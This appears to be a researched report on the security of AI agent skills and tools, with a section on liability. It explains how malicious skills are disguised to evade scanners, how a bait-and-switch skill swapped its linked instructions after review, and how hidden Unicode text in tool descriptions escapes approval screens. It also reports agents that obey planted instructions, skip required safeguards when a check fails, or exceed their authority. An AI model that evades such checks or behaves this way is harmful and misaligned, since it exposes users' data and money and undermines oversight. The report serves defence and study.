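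One kind of disguise got past each of the eight scanners more than 90% of the time, and the other got past six of them more than 80% of the time. These rates count only skills that the scanner had flagged before they were disguised.

In a separate test on 622 real malicious skills, a Cisco scanner caught 98.6% of the originals but only 10.1% after they were disguised to evade that scanner. A high detection rate on known malicious skills is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will stop an attacker who prepares for it.

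A disguise that made a skill work badly would be less useful to an attacker, because people would stop using the skill. The researchers disguised the skills in a set of 87 ordinary tasks and gave them to agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither agent did measurably worse.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits had similar success around the beginning of June, when it got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Registries also have to give honest publishers some explanation when they block a skill by mistake. ClawHub lets publishers download the scan results for a blocked version and upload a corrected one, which also helps attackers revise skills that were blocked.

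Ji and colleagues suggest keeping these scanners as a lightweight first filter, but basing the decision to trust a skill on what it does when it runs.

### A trial run in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without reaching anyone's real files. The Hong Kong team built a sandbox test called SkillDetonate.

1. An agent in the sandbox carries out a task with the skill.
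2. If the agent or one of the skill's scripts opens a sensitive file, such as one holding passwords, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
3. The system records which files and programs the skill uses and where it sends data. It can follow the marked data from one program to another even if a program encrypts it.
4. If new instructions appear in the skill's folder during the run, the agent carries those out too.
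5. The system reports the skill if marked data goes to an address outside an approved list, if the skill writes to a folder it has no business changing, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

For the receipt skill, such a test could show that a copy of the saved passwords left the computer, however innocent the script looked. Following the data also prevents false alarms. When the researchers turned off this tracking, the system wrongly flagged 16% of harmless skills, because many legitimate tools open a sensitive file or use the network.

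With all its parts switched on, the test caught 97% of synthetic attacks, averaged over the originals and both disguised versions, and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of the 622 real malicious skills. Disguises made little difference to either result.

The 2% figure represents three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, so the true rate could plausibly be nearly 6%. The figure for real skills also needs caution because it covers only 622 of the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected. The researchers left out the other 81 because their harmful effects couldn't be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the test would have caught about 77%. Two accounts were the source of 81% of the full collection, and so of more than three-quarters of the 622, which means the test might do better or worse against other attackers.

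Most of the real skills that escaped detection did so because the test agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it. A firm would want its own agent to do this, but it makes for a poor test because another customer's agent might obey. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that carries out every instruction it finds. Other skills did nothing because they needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked. A malicious skill could also be written to detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until the test ends.

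Each test took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Testing all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues counted on ClawHub would take one machine about five months, or a hundred machines about a day and a half. A registry with a sizeable budget could do that, but it would also have to test each new version.

### What an alarm means when malicious skills are rare

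Even for an accurate test, the share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate, which is the share of all tested skills that are malicious. The table shows the results for 100,000 skills at two base rates, using a test that catches 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The first rate is close to what Liu and colleagues found in two large indexes of public code, and the second is close to what Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

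| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 12,000 |
| Malicious skills flagged (97%) | 155 | 11,640 |
| Harmless skills flagged (2%) | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Chance that a flagged skill is malicious | 7% | 87% |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 360 |
| Chance that an unflagged skill is malicious | 0.005% | 0.4% |

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of malicious skills the test detects and *f* the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, then

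chance = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At a base rate of 0.16%, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is 0.0016 × 0.97 ÷ (0.0016 × 0.97 + 0.9984 × 0.02) ≈ 0.07. Harmless skills so outnumber malicious ones that a 2% false-positive rate produces about 13 false alarms for every correct one. Even if the test detected every malicious skill, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at a 97% detection rate, the test would have to flag no more than about one harmless skill in 640.

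This matters most to a registry, which must decide what to do with the flagged skills. Removing them all would stop 155 malicious skills but also punish about 2,000 honest publishers. It would take a person about 500 hours to review the false alarms at 15 minutes each. During an attack like ClawHavoc, though, a registry could reasonably hide every flagged skill and review them afterwards.

The firm, by contrast, needs only one receipt reader, so it loses little by rejecting a flagged skill that is probably harmless and choosing another. At the lower base rate, a pass also reduces the chance that the skill is malicious from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 20,000, if the test's measured rates hold for the skills on offer and nothing changes after the test.

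### What signatures and fixed versions establish

A registry can also check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it. Verifying a publisher's account or domain makes impersonation harder. A stranger can't publish under a payment company's domain, but can register a similar one and pass the same check. A verified publisher can also become malicious, as postmark-mcp's publisher did, or lose control of an account, as happened to the developer whose token the TrojanPony attackers stole.

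A digital signature on a file works much like a signature on a web request. A valid one shows that the holder of the publisher's private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This would help the firm if it downloaded a well-known skill from a site that re-hosts other people's work. The signature would not show that the skill was safe, because an attacker can sign malware as easily as an honest developer can sign a useful tool.

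An operator who pins a tool, or fixes its version, should use a hash, because some systems let a publisher attach the same version number to different files. According to Model Context Protocol, the official MCP registry accepts a hash, called a digest, for container images, which package a program with the other software it needs. On skills.sh, an audit can identify the exact revision of the code it covers.

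One such audit, skills.sh's *deepsec* (2026), also shows why fixing the skill's version may not be enough. Socket found that this apparently legitimate skill installs other components that can change. The firm could keep the exact version that Socket examined and still run different code next month, unless it also fixed the versions of those components.

Keeping a tool at a fixed version also delays repairs. If the receipt skill's author corrects a security flaw, the firm doesn't get the correction until someone approves the new version. It would be more practical for a small firm to rely on a registry that reviewed each update and showed what had changed than to read every new file itself.

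### A skill that changed after it passed review

In June 2026 the security company AIR showed how an approved skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. The Hacker News reports that AIR wrote a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a collection of skills on GitHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 stars, so the new skill looked well established from the start.

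AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to skills.sh, marked it safe. For setup instructions, the skill sent agents to a web address that resembled Google's but belonged to AIR. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation.

Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which let the company count the agents it had reached. An attacker's script could have used the agent's access to read files or enter other systems.

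AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method is easier to verify. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found the submission, the review and the file itself on GitHub. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report on 22 June.

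A careful reviewer could have compared the address with Google's and rejected the skill. Anthropic's rule against fetching instructions from outside sources would also have excluded the skill, if a reviewer had recognised that a link to documentation was a source of instructions. Anthropic's requirement that developers own or control the domains their software uses would have helped less, because AIR did own this one.

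### What to do about changes nobody can inspect in advance

A registry can require authors to include their instructions in the skill's folder, so that a reviewer can read them and a hash can cover them. The receipt skill could still look up today's exchange rate, because that is data the task needs. If the skill had to follow formatting rules on the author's website, the author could include a copy and submit a new version of the skill when the rules changed. This would be less convenient for honest authors, but it would remove the opening that AIR used.

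That solution doesn't work for code on the author's own server, because a reviewer can only send requests to the server and look at the answers. Anthropic requires developers to supply a test account with sample data. This makes testing easier, but the developer then knows which account belongs to the reviewer, and a dishonest one could make the server behave well only for that account. Repeated tests from ordinary accounts would be harder to recognise, though they still wouldn't reveal copying on the server.

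An approval should therefore expire when a tool changes, and registries should recheck even tools that seem unchanged. Some already do part of this. ClawHub arranged for VirusTotal to rescan its skills every day, and Anthropic says it reviews software before and after listing it. A repeat scan of the same files would have missed AIR's replacement page. To catch the change, the registry would have to run the skill again or fetch the linked page and compare it with the earlier copy.

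When a check finds a problem, removing the tool quickly limits how many more people install it, but removal can be slow. When the official MCP registry marks a server as deleted, Model Context Protocol leaves marketplaces that copy the registry's entries to remove their own listings. It expects them to collect updates about once an hour. A marketplace that does so could remove the server the same day, but one that doesn't could keep offering it indefinitely.

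Removing a tool from a registry also leaves the copies people have already installed. The agent's program could regularly check its installed tools against a list of withdrawn ones and disable any matches. The list would need to identify tools by their hashes as well as their names, because attackers often publish the same skill under dozens of names. Honest authors would also need a quick way to appeal, since a mistaken entry could disable a tool for every operator at once.

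## What limits the damage when a tool turns out to be hostile?

The receipt-reading skill could pass every check and yet be malicious. A firm that has set up its agent carefully can still prevent nearly all theft of passwords and files, even if the model follows every instruction in the skill. It is much harder to stop the skill from misusing something the agent has to do anyway, such as reading a total off a receipt and paying it.

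Few agents come with limits on the damage a hostile tool can do. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent by default acts as a single user with full access to all its tools and data, so an attacker who controls the model can use everything at once.

The table shows how each of five measures would work on its own against four things the skill might try, assuming the firm has configured the measure well. Isolation here covers only the skill's script.

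| What the skill tries | Narrow credentials | Isolation | Network list | Gateway | Information-flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its script sends saved passwords to the author | Limit what the author can do with them | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Its instructions have the agent email a bank statement to the author | Stop it if the agent can't send email | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stop it |
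| Its instructions have the agent pay a "clearing account" | Stop it if the payment key works only for listed accounts | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stop it only if the skill's text counts as untrusted |
| Its script reports a total that is too high | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the loss | Stop it only if a person must confirm the amount |

### Narrow, expiring credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. The firm's agent needs to read receipts, so its email key could allow reading but not sending. Its payment key could work only for accounts the firm has listed, up to a daily maximum. The email provider would then block the bank-statement theft, and the payment company would block the payment to the clearing account.

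Credentials can also expire. A key that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old log file a month later. But a malicious script can immediately send the key to its author, who can use it before it expires. It is safer to keep the key where the agent can't read it. A separate program can hold the key and add it to each request after the request leaves the agent, so neither the model nor the skill's script has a copy.

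Huang and colleagues recommend separate permissions for each tool, but the firm can narrow a permission only if the service supports it. The expense website offers only an ordinary login, which also lets the agent change bank details.

### Isolating the script and limiting its connections

The firm can run the skill's script in a container or virtual machine that holds only the photograph the script is working on. If the script looks for saved passwords, it finds none, and the theft stops before anything leaves the computer.

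A network list is a second barrier in case someone has left the passwords within the script's reach. The firm lists the addresses a program may contact, and the system blocks all others. A script that reads photographs on the firm's computer needs no connections, so its list can be empty.

Listing permitted addresses works much better than listing forbidden ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, two clients, Cursor and Cline, downloaded and ran remote scripts when told to, although they rejected suspicious names such as attacker.com. An attacker could get past that check by registering a less suspicious name. But a list of permitted addresses doesn't control what a program sends to them. For example, the agent needs access to its email provider, and a stolen bank statement can be emailed out as an attachment.

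Huang and colleagues did not test whether the seven clients they studied isolated tools in this way, and they couldn't confirm from public documents that any did. Three possibly did, three did not, and one was unclear. The products may have changed since November 2025.

Isolating the script also leaves the skill's written instructions untouched, because the agent follows those with its own tools. A stricter approach is to stop data from passing between tools. Maloyan and Namiot measured the cost:

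| Data passing between tool servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strict rule makes the agent so much less useful because many tasks consist of moving data between tools. The firm's agent, for example, has to take a total from an email and enter it on the expense website. The exact figures deserve little weight because the models date from 2024 and the paper credits its own defence with the 8.7% rate even though that defence asks the user by default.

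### A gateway that checks every call

A gateway is a program between the model and its tools that compares each call with fixed rules. The firm's rules might look like this:

```
read_file       only in the folder of new receipts
send_email      only to addresses at the firm
send_payment    only to listed accounts, up to $200 each and $500 a day
anything else   ask a person
```

The email to the skill's author breaks the rule on addresses, and the payment to the clearing account breaks the rule on accounts. The rules are ordinary code, so no wording in a skill can override them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such systems to the reference monitor of 1970s computer security, which has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for someone to verify. A gateway doesn't check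 every access if a script can act without going through it. When the agent runs the receipt script, the gateway receives only the call to run it, not the actions the script then takes, so the script still needs a sandbox.

*Progent* (2025) describes a permission system of this kind and tests it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Progent's rules cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With a cruder filter that allowed or blocked whole tools regardless of the values in the call, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks.

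Few small firms could write the rules for every task, but Progent can have a language model write them. Most failures of these automatic rules came from malicious calls whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Progent's developers doubt that a person could have told them apart either. A malicious tool installed to read receipts would be an example.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have mostly tested these systems on attacks written before the defence existed. Twelve earlier defences, which tried to make the model itself resist, also did well on such tests, but attackers who knew how the defences worked then beat most of them more than 90% of the time. To see whether Progent would also fail, Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open model. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get round it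 succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they tried only one handwritten attack template on one weak model.

### Labelling data by its origin

A gateway rule checks the values in a call but not where they came from. Information-flow rules add a check on origin. The system labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, and the labels stay with the data as the agent uses it. One kind of rule keeps untrusted data from steering the agent's actions. Another keeps secrets from reaching anyone not entitled to them, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) focuses mainly on this kind.

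The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. For the firm's expense claims, it would work as follows.

1. A planning model reads the firm's request, but not the emails or receipts. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves untrusted material, a second model reads it. This model has no tools. It might extract the total from a receipt, and the interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
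4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the inputs against the firm's policies and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in a receipt can therefore corrupt the total but can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent change a password only if the new one came from the user. If the firm had a similar policy for bank details, it would block the new account number the fraudster emailed, because the number's label would show that it came from an email. The theft of the bank statement would also fail, because the skill's author isn't permitted to read it.

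CaMeL is less suited to defending against a hostile tool than against a hostile email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts tool descriptions among the trusted information on which the plan may depend. A skill's instructions would also be trusted if the planning model read them. If those instructions routed all reimbursements through a clearing account, the planning model could write that account number into its program, and Nikolaou and colleagues' system labels values written directly into the program as trusted. AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool outputs, so the published results don't measure this risk.

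The firm could close the gap by using the skill only to turn a photograph into a total, without letting it direct the rest of the task. This would work for a receipt reader, but not for skills meant to instruct an agent through a whole job.

Even then, the total would be untrusted. If the firm banned untrusted values from setting a payment amount, it would block every claim, because every total comes from a photograph. It would have to either let a person confirm each amount or accept unconfirmed totals up to some limit.

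### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the attacks it was designed to stop were successful. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, which raises the price of each task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues retested CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent in charge of the others, and made 949 attack attempts on each model in each setup.

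| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the point where one agent hands work to another. In one demonstration, the researchers asked the lead agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, which the lead agent copied into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. With it, no attack succeeded on any model.

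On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures happened because the planning model must write its program before it sees any data. If an email contained two receipts when the program expected one, the firm's agent couldn't add a step.

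GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in these tests even without protection, so the tests can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt might still succeed against the model. The researchers also ran CaMeL without policies on who may read what, so their figures don't include the overhead of protecting secrets.

Nikolaou and colleagues did test CaMeL with such policies switched on, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Many of the failures came from the model's planning mistakes, but in 17 cases both CaMeL and CaMeLoT, the researchers' extension of it, blocked a harmless task.

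CaMeLoT checks the entire program before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as having a person confirm new bank details before the agent pays. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the results show what the extension adds but give little evidence of how often it would help.

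Labels also have to persist between tasks, or a malicious note in the agent's memory could be mistaken for the firm's own a month later. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that preserves the labels on an agent's saved data from one request to the next.

### What an approval screen leaves out

Most of these measures refer anything unusual to a person as a last step. This protects the firm only if the screen shows the important information and the person reads it.

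*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) showed that an approval screen can omit text the model reads. Rashidi hid the text using a set of obsolete characters that includes an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter. Common programs display nothing for these characters, but a model receives them like any other text. One tool's description read "Formats code neatly" on the approval screen, but the model also received a hidden instruction to steal data.

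Rashidi tried eight ways of getting an attacker's text to a model through a real MCP connection. All eight delivered the text, and four got past a simple keyword filter. Only text written in invisible characters also escaped the approval screen. The protocol did not require a new approval in any of the eight cases, even when a tool's description changed after the user had accepted it. The results were the same with three libraries for building servers.

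The tests used a simple imitation of the approval screens in real products and didn't include a model, so they don't show whether a model would follow the instructions. Such instructions never worked in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, so this trick may do little harm at present. But it shows that a person can approve something different from what the model receives. Rashidi proposes that the screen show a visible mark for every character it can't display, or reject the tool.

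Fully visible text can be just as unhelpful. One of Rashidi's test tools had default settings that turned off the agent's sandbox and allowed network access. A careful reader could have spotted them, but an agent that accepts defaults would have removed its own protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show only a one-line raw command.

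### Whether people read what they approve

In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The sample is tiny, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also found weak review by users in real incidents. It analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request had not shown what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often a person's refusal prevented harm.

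Software also can't safely treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

Asking for approval less often should help if the remaining requests are the important ones. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a particular boundary, such as one folder, whereas an ordinary one covers everything the tool can do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effect of an action. The designs averaged 0.75 approval requests per task and completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, though the approvers were simulated. It would make sense for the firm's agent to ask about every new account number and show where the number came from, but not to ask before opening each receipt.

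Another option is to let a model decide which actions need a person's approval, as some coding agents already do. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after ambiguous instructions.

### When a safety check breaks down

An agent can also skip a safeguard without having read any malicious text. Suppose the firm has told its agent to compare each account number with the employee's record before paying. If the comparison program is down, the agent may try to be helpful by paying without the check.

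In November, *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks, each with a required safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it. In some of the 756 runs, the researchers made the safeguard fail. An attacker could cause the same failure by using up a shared scanning service's quota.

When the researchers deliberately made the safeguard fail, the agent dropped it and carried on in 41 of 249 completed runs. When tools failed at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still finished the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so an operator who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the safeguard was gone. In a follow-up, agents planned unprotected actions in 68 runs even after receiving genuine, digitally signed notice that a check had failed.

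Even when nothing failed, agents skipped a required safeguard in 84 of 251 runs. Several of the models were old, including GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may skip safeguards less often. But the result shows that a safeguard is unreliable if it exists only as an instruction to the model.

Ma and colleagues' solution, ARGUS, attaches the safeguard to the action itself. It allows an upload by any route only with valid proof that a scan covered this exact version of the file. It can try out an alternative plan on copies of the files, and it checks the conditions again just before each action. In a separate experiment with four models, agents lost a protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in 576 scheduled runs with it. This is the expected result if agents cannot bypass the check.

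When safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that just refused unsafe actions. It finished 21 of 33 when ARGUS also listed the safe alternatives available.

The researchers also tested scripted payments on a local ledger. When a fee rose from 20 to 21, ARGUS required a new approval, even though the higher fee was within the limit. Across payments and three other areas, it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission when it also checked whether the agent still had authority to act, and none when it didn't. ARGUS protects only actions that its operator has registered as sensitive, so none of these checks apply to a tool that acts outside it.

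### Harm through permitted actions

None of these measures can detect harm that looks like the agent's ordinary work. For example, suppose the receipt skill adds $9 to every hotel bill. The payments still go to the right people for plausible amounts, and an employee working with the skill's author could collect the difference.

Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up gradually. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one. Such a limit is easy to add once someone has thought of the attack, but a rule can't cover a harm nobody foresaw. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

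The firm also cannot control what happens to data outside its own systems. It can block the skill from contacting the server run by the skill's author, but if it allows the connection, it cannot limit what the author does with the photographs. It also cannot control how well the expense website protects the claims filed there.

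## Who answers for harm done through a chain of tools and services?

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper reads and approves the receipt-reading skill. In April, the skill's author adds a line telling the agent to email the firm's client file to an outside address "for matching". The agent installs the update automatically and sends the file. It contains the bank details of one client, a private individual, because the firm once sent them a refund. A thief uses those details to take $3,000 from the client's account.

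The client has to find out who caused the loss and then find someone who must pay for it. The theft is fairly easy to trace to the firm but much harder to trace to the skill's author. The firm is most likely to pay, unless the client's bank refunds the money first. The European Union's new product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, don't cover this kind of loss.

### Records that link an action to a person

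Most current proposals for tracing agents build on ideas in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). One is the agent identifier, a label on an agent's output, such as a header on its requests to a service. A simple identifier shows only that some agent was involved, but a more specific one identifies the particular agent and can come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying system, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received reports of an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

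An activity log records what went into and came out of an agent. Both the company that runs the agent and the providers of its tools can keep one. The company's log better shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while a provider's log better shows what the tool itself did. Companies may have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped running, because some harm takes time to appear.

Tracing also requires delegation records, which show who authorised whom. If the bookkeeper gives the agent a task and the agent starts a sub-agent to do part of it, the record should show both steps.

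For the April theft, the useful records would be spread across several organisations.

| Record | Who might have it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Log of sent mail | Email provider | The firm's account sent the client file |
| Delegation record | The firm | The bookkeeper let the agent use the mailbox |
| Context sent to the model | Model developer | The skill's new instruction, just before the agent obeyed it |
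| Hash of the installed skill | The firm | Which version the agent was using |
| Publishing history | Registry | Which account uploaded that version |

The mail log and the delegation record lead only to the firm. Nobody gave the skill's author any authority, so even a perfect delegation record would not include the author. The other three records could lead to the author's registry account, but a criminal can open one under a false name.

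Detailed logs also threaten privacy, because a record of what an agent does is largely a record of its user's affairs. Chan and colleagues note that some model providers promise business customers not to log their inputs and outputs. Under one such arrangement, Google kept the logs for 72 hours, so they would be gone by the time a client noticed the theft a week later. They suggest collecting more data where the risk is higher, and giving investigators records that identify a user only if the investigators show a compelling need. They do not call for governments to impose these measures immediately.

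### Where the trail breaks off

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on standards, laws and products for identifying agents. It found that existing technology handles one step of delegation well. OAuth is a common way to let a program use someone's account without the password. A proposed extension gives the agent a digital pass that names both the user and the agent, so a service can tell the bookkeeper's own requests from those the agent makes on the bookkeeper's behalf.

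When agents pass work to other agents, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Permissions should narrow at each step, so that an agent that may only read receipts can't start another that may send payments. But no widely used digital pass records the whole chain, and services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. An early IETF draft addresses part of the problem, but its security considerations section was still a placeholder when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

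In the Model Context Protocol, a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the approval that justified it. If a task crosses three organisations, no standard ensures that their logs are consistent or even use compatible formats.

These gaps don't matter yet at many organisations, because they haven't given their agents identities of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations had done so. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys, so no one can tell from a service's log which agent or employee made a request. The firm has the same problem on the expense website, where its agent logs in with the firm's password.

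But better credentials would not have prevented the April theft, because credentials, like signatures on web requests, stay valid even when an agent obeys a malicious instruction.

### Why it is hard to say which agent did it

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model, and works with a group of cheap Qwen agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

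An investigator would get different numbers by counting the models, the running copies or the groups that pursued a common goal. Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why no simple rule works.

- Many copies of an agent can work on one task as a swarm.
- Agents built on different companies' models can work together as a unit.
- A developer can gradually replace an agent's model, instructions and memory until nothing of the original remains.
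- An agent may exist only for the length of a small task.
- Someone can copy an agent with all, some or none of its memory, which makes it unclear which copy continues the original.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from inside its model, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, and it helps to consider each separately in the April theft. The model may be the same one that millions of other people use. The agent's configuration includes the altered skill. The running process may have ended minutes after the theft. The delegated authority came from the bookkeeper. The client mainly needs to trace the delegated authority to find a responsible person, and to examine the configuration to explain what went wrong.

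### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean linking an agent's action to a responsible person. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals so that courts can penalise the agents themselves. They think this is necessary because the people behind an agent often can't foresee or prevent what it does. They compare penalising only those people to holding only the employer liable when a shop employee commits murder, which would do little to deter the employee.

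Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official acts would require a digital certificate, and a public record would link the certificate to the owners. The AI systems in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and to avoid harm that could cost the A-corp damages. Badly managed A-corps would run out of resources.

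The ownership record is the more convincing part, because it resembles ordinary company registration and doesn't depend on AI systems' goals. The rest assumes that agents respond to financial penalties, which Kolt doubts. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, so it doesn't have to value money for its own sake.

The proposal would do little for the client in this case. The skill's author would not use a certificate that led back to them. An owner could also leave an A-corp with so little money that a victim who won in court would collect nothing. Arbel and colleagues accept that too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, and discuss making them mandatory.

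### What the EU's new rules cover

Once the client has found the people involved, it can claim compensation in three main ways. A negligence claim requires proof that someone had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and caused the loss as a result. A contract claim depends on a broken promise, and usually only the parties to the contract can bring the claim. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful.

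The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates product liability for software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, can count as new.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains the reasoning behind its rules in recitals, which count software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or over the internet. The recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software". This makes the status of skills uncertain, because a skill's script is software when it runs, but its instructions are ordinary text, even though they direct a program.

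Open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Posting it in an open repository doesn't change that. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, even though the original author isn't. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as a commercial activity, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

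None of this helps the client, because the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Data leaks and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. The thief copied the bank details without destroying them, and the missing $3,000 is a financial loss. If a malicious skill had instead erased family photographs from someone's home computer, the directive could have applied.

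The client can still bring a claim under national negligence or contract law, or under data protection law, because the directive leaves those rights intact. In negligence cases, however, courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss when the parties had no contract or other close relationship.

### The firm

The firm is the client's most promising target. It held the client's details and probably had a contractual duty to protect them. The client could also argue that the firm was negligent because it gave the agent access to the client file when the agent needed only receipts, and let it install updates without review.

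The firm can't easily blame its agent, because the agent is not a legal person. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which Air Canada had to take responsibility for wrong information its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger. That case concerned a misleading promise, not a theft, but it shows that a company can be liable for what its software does.

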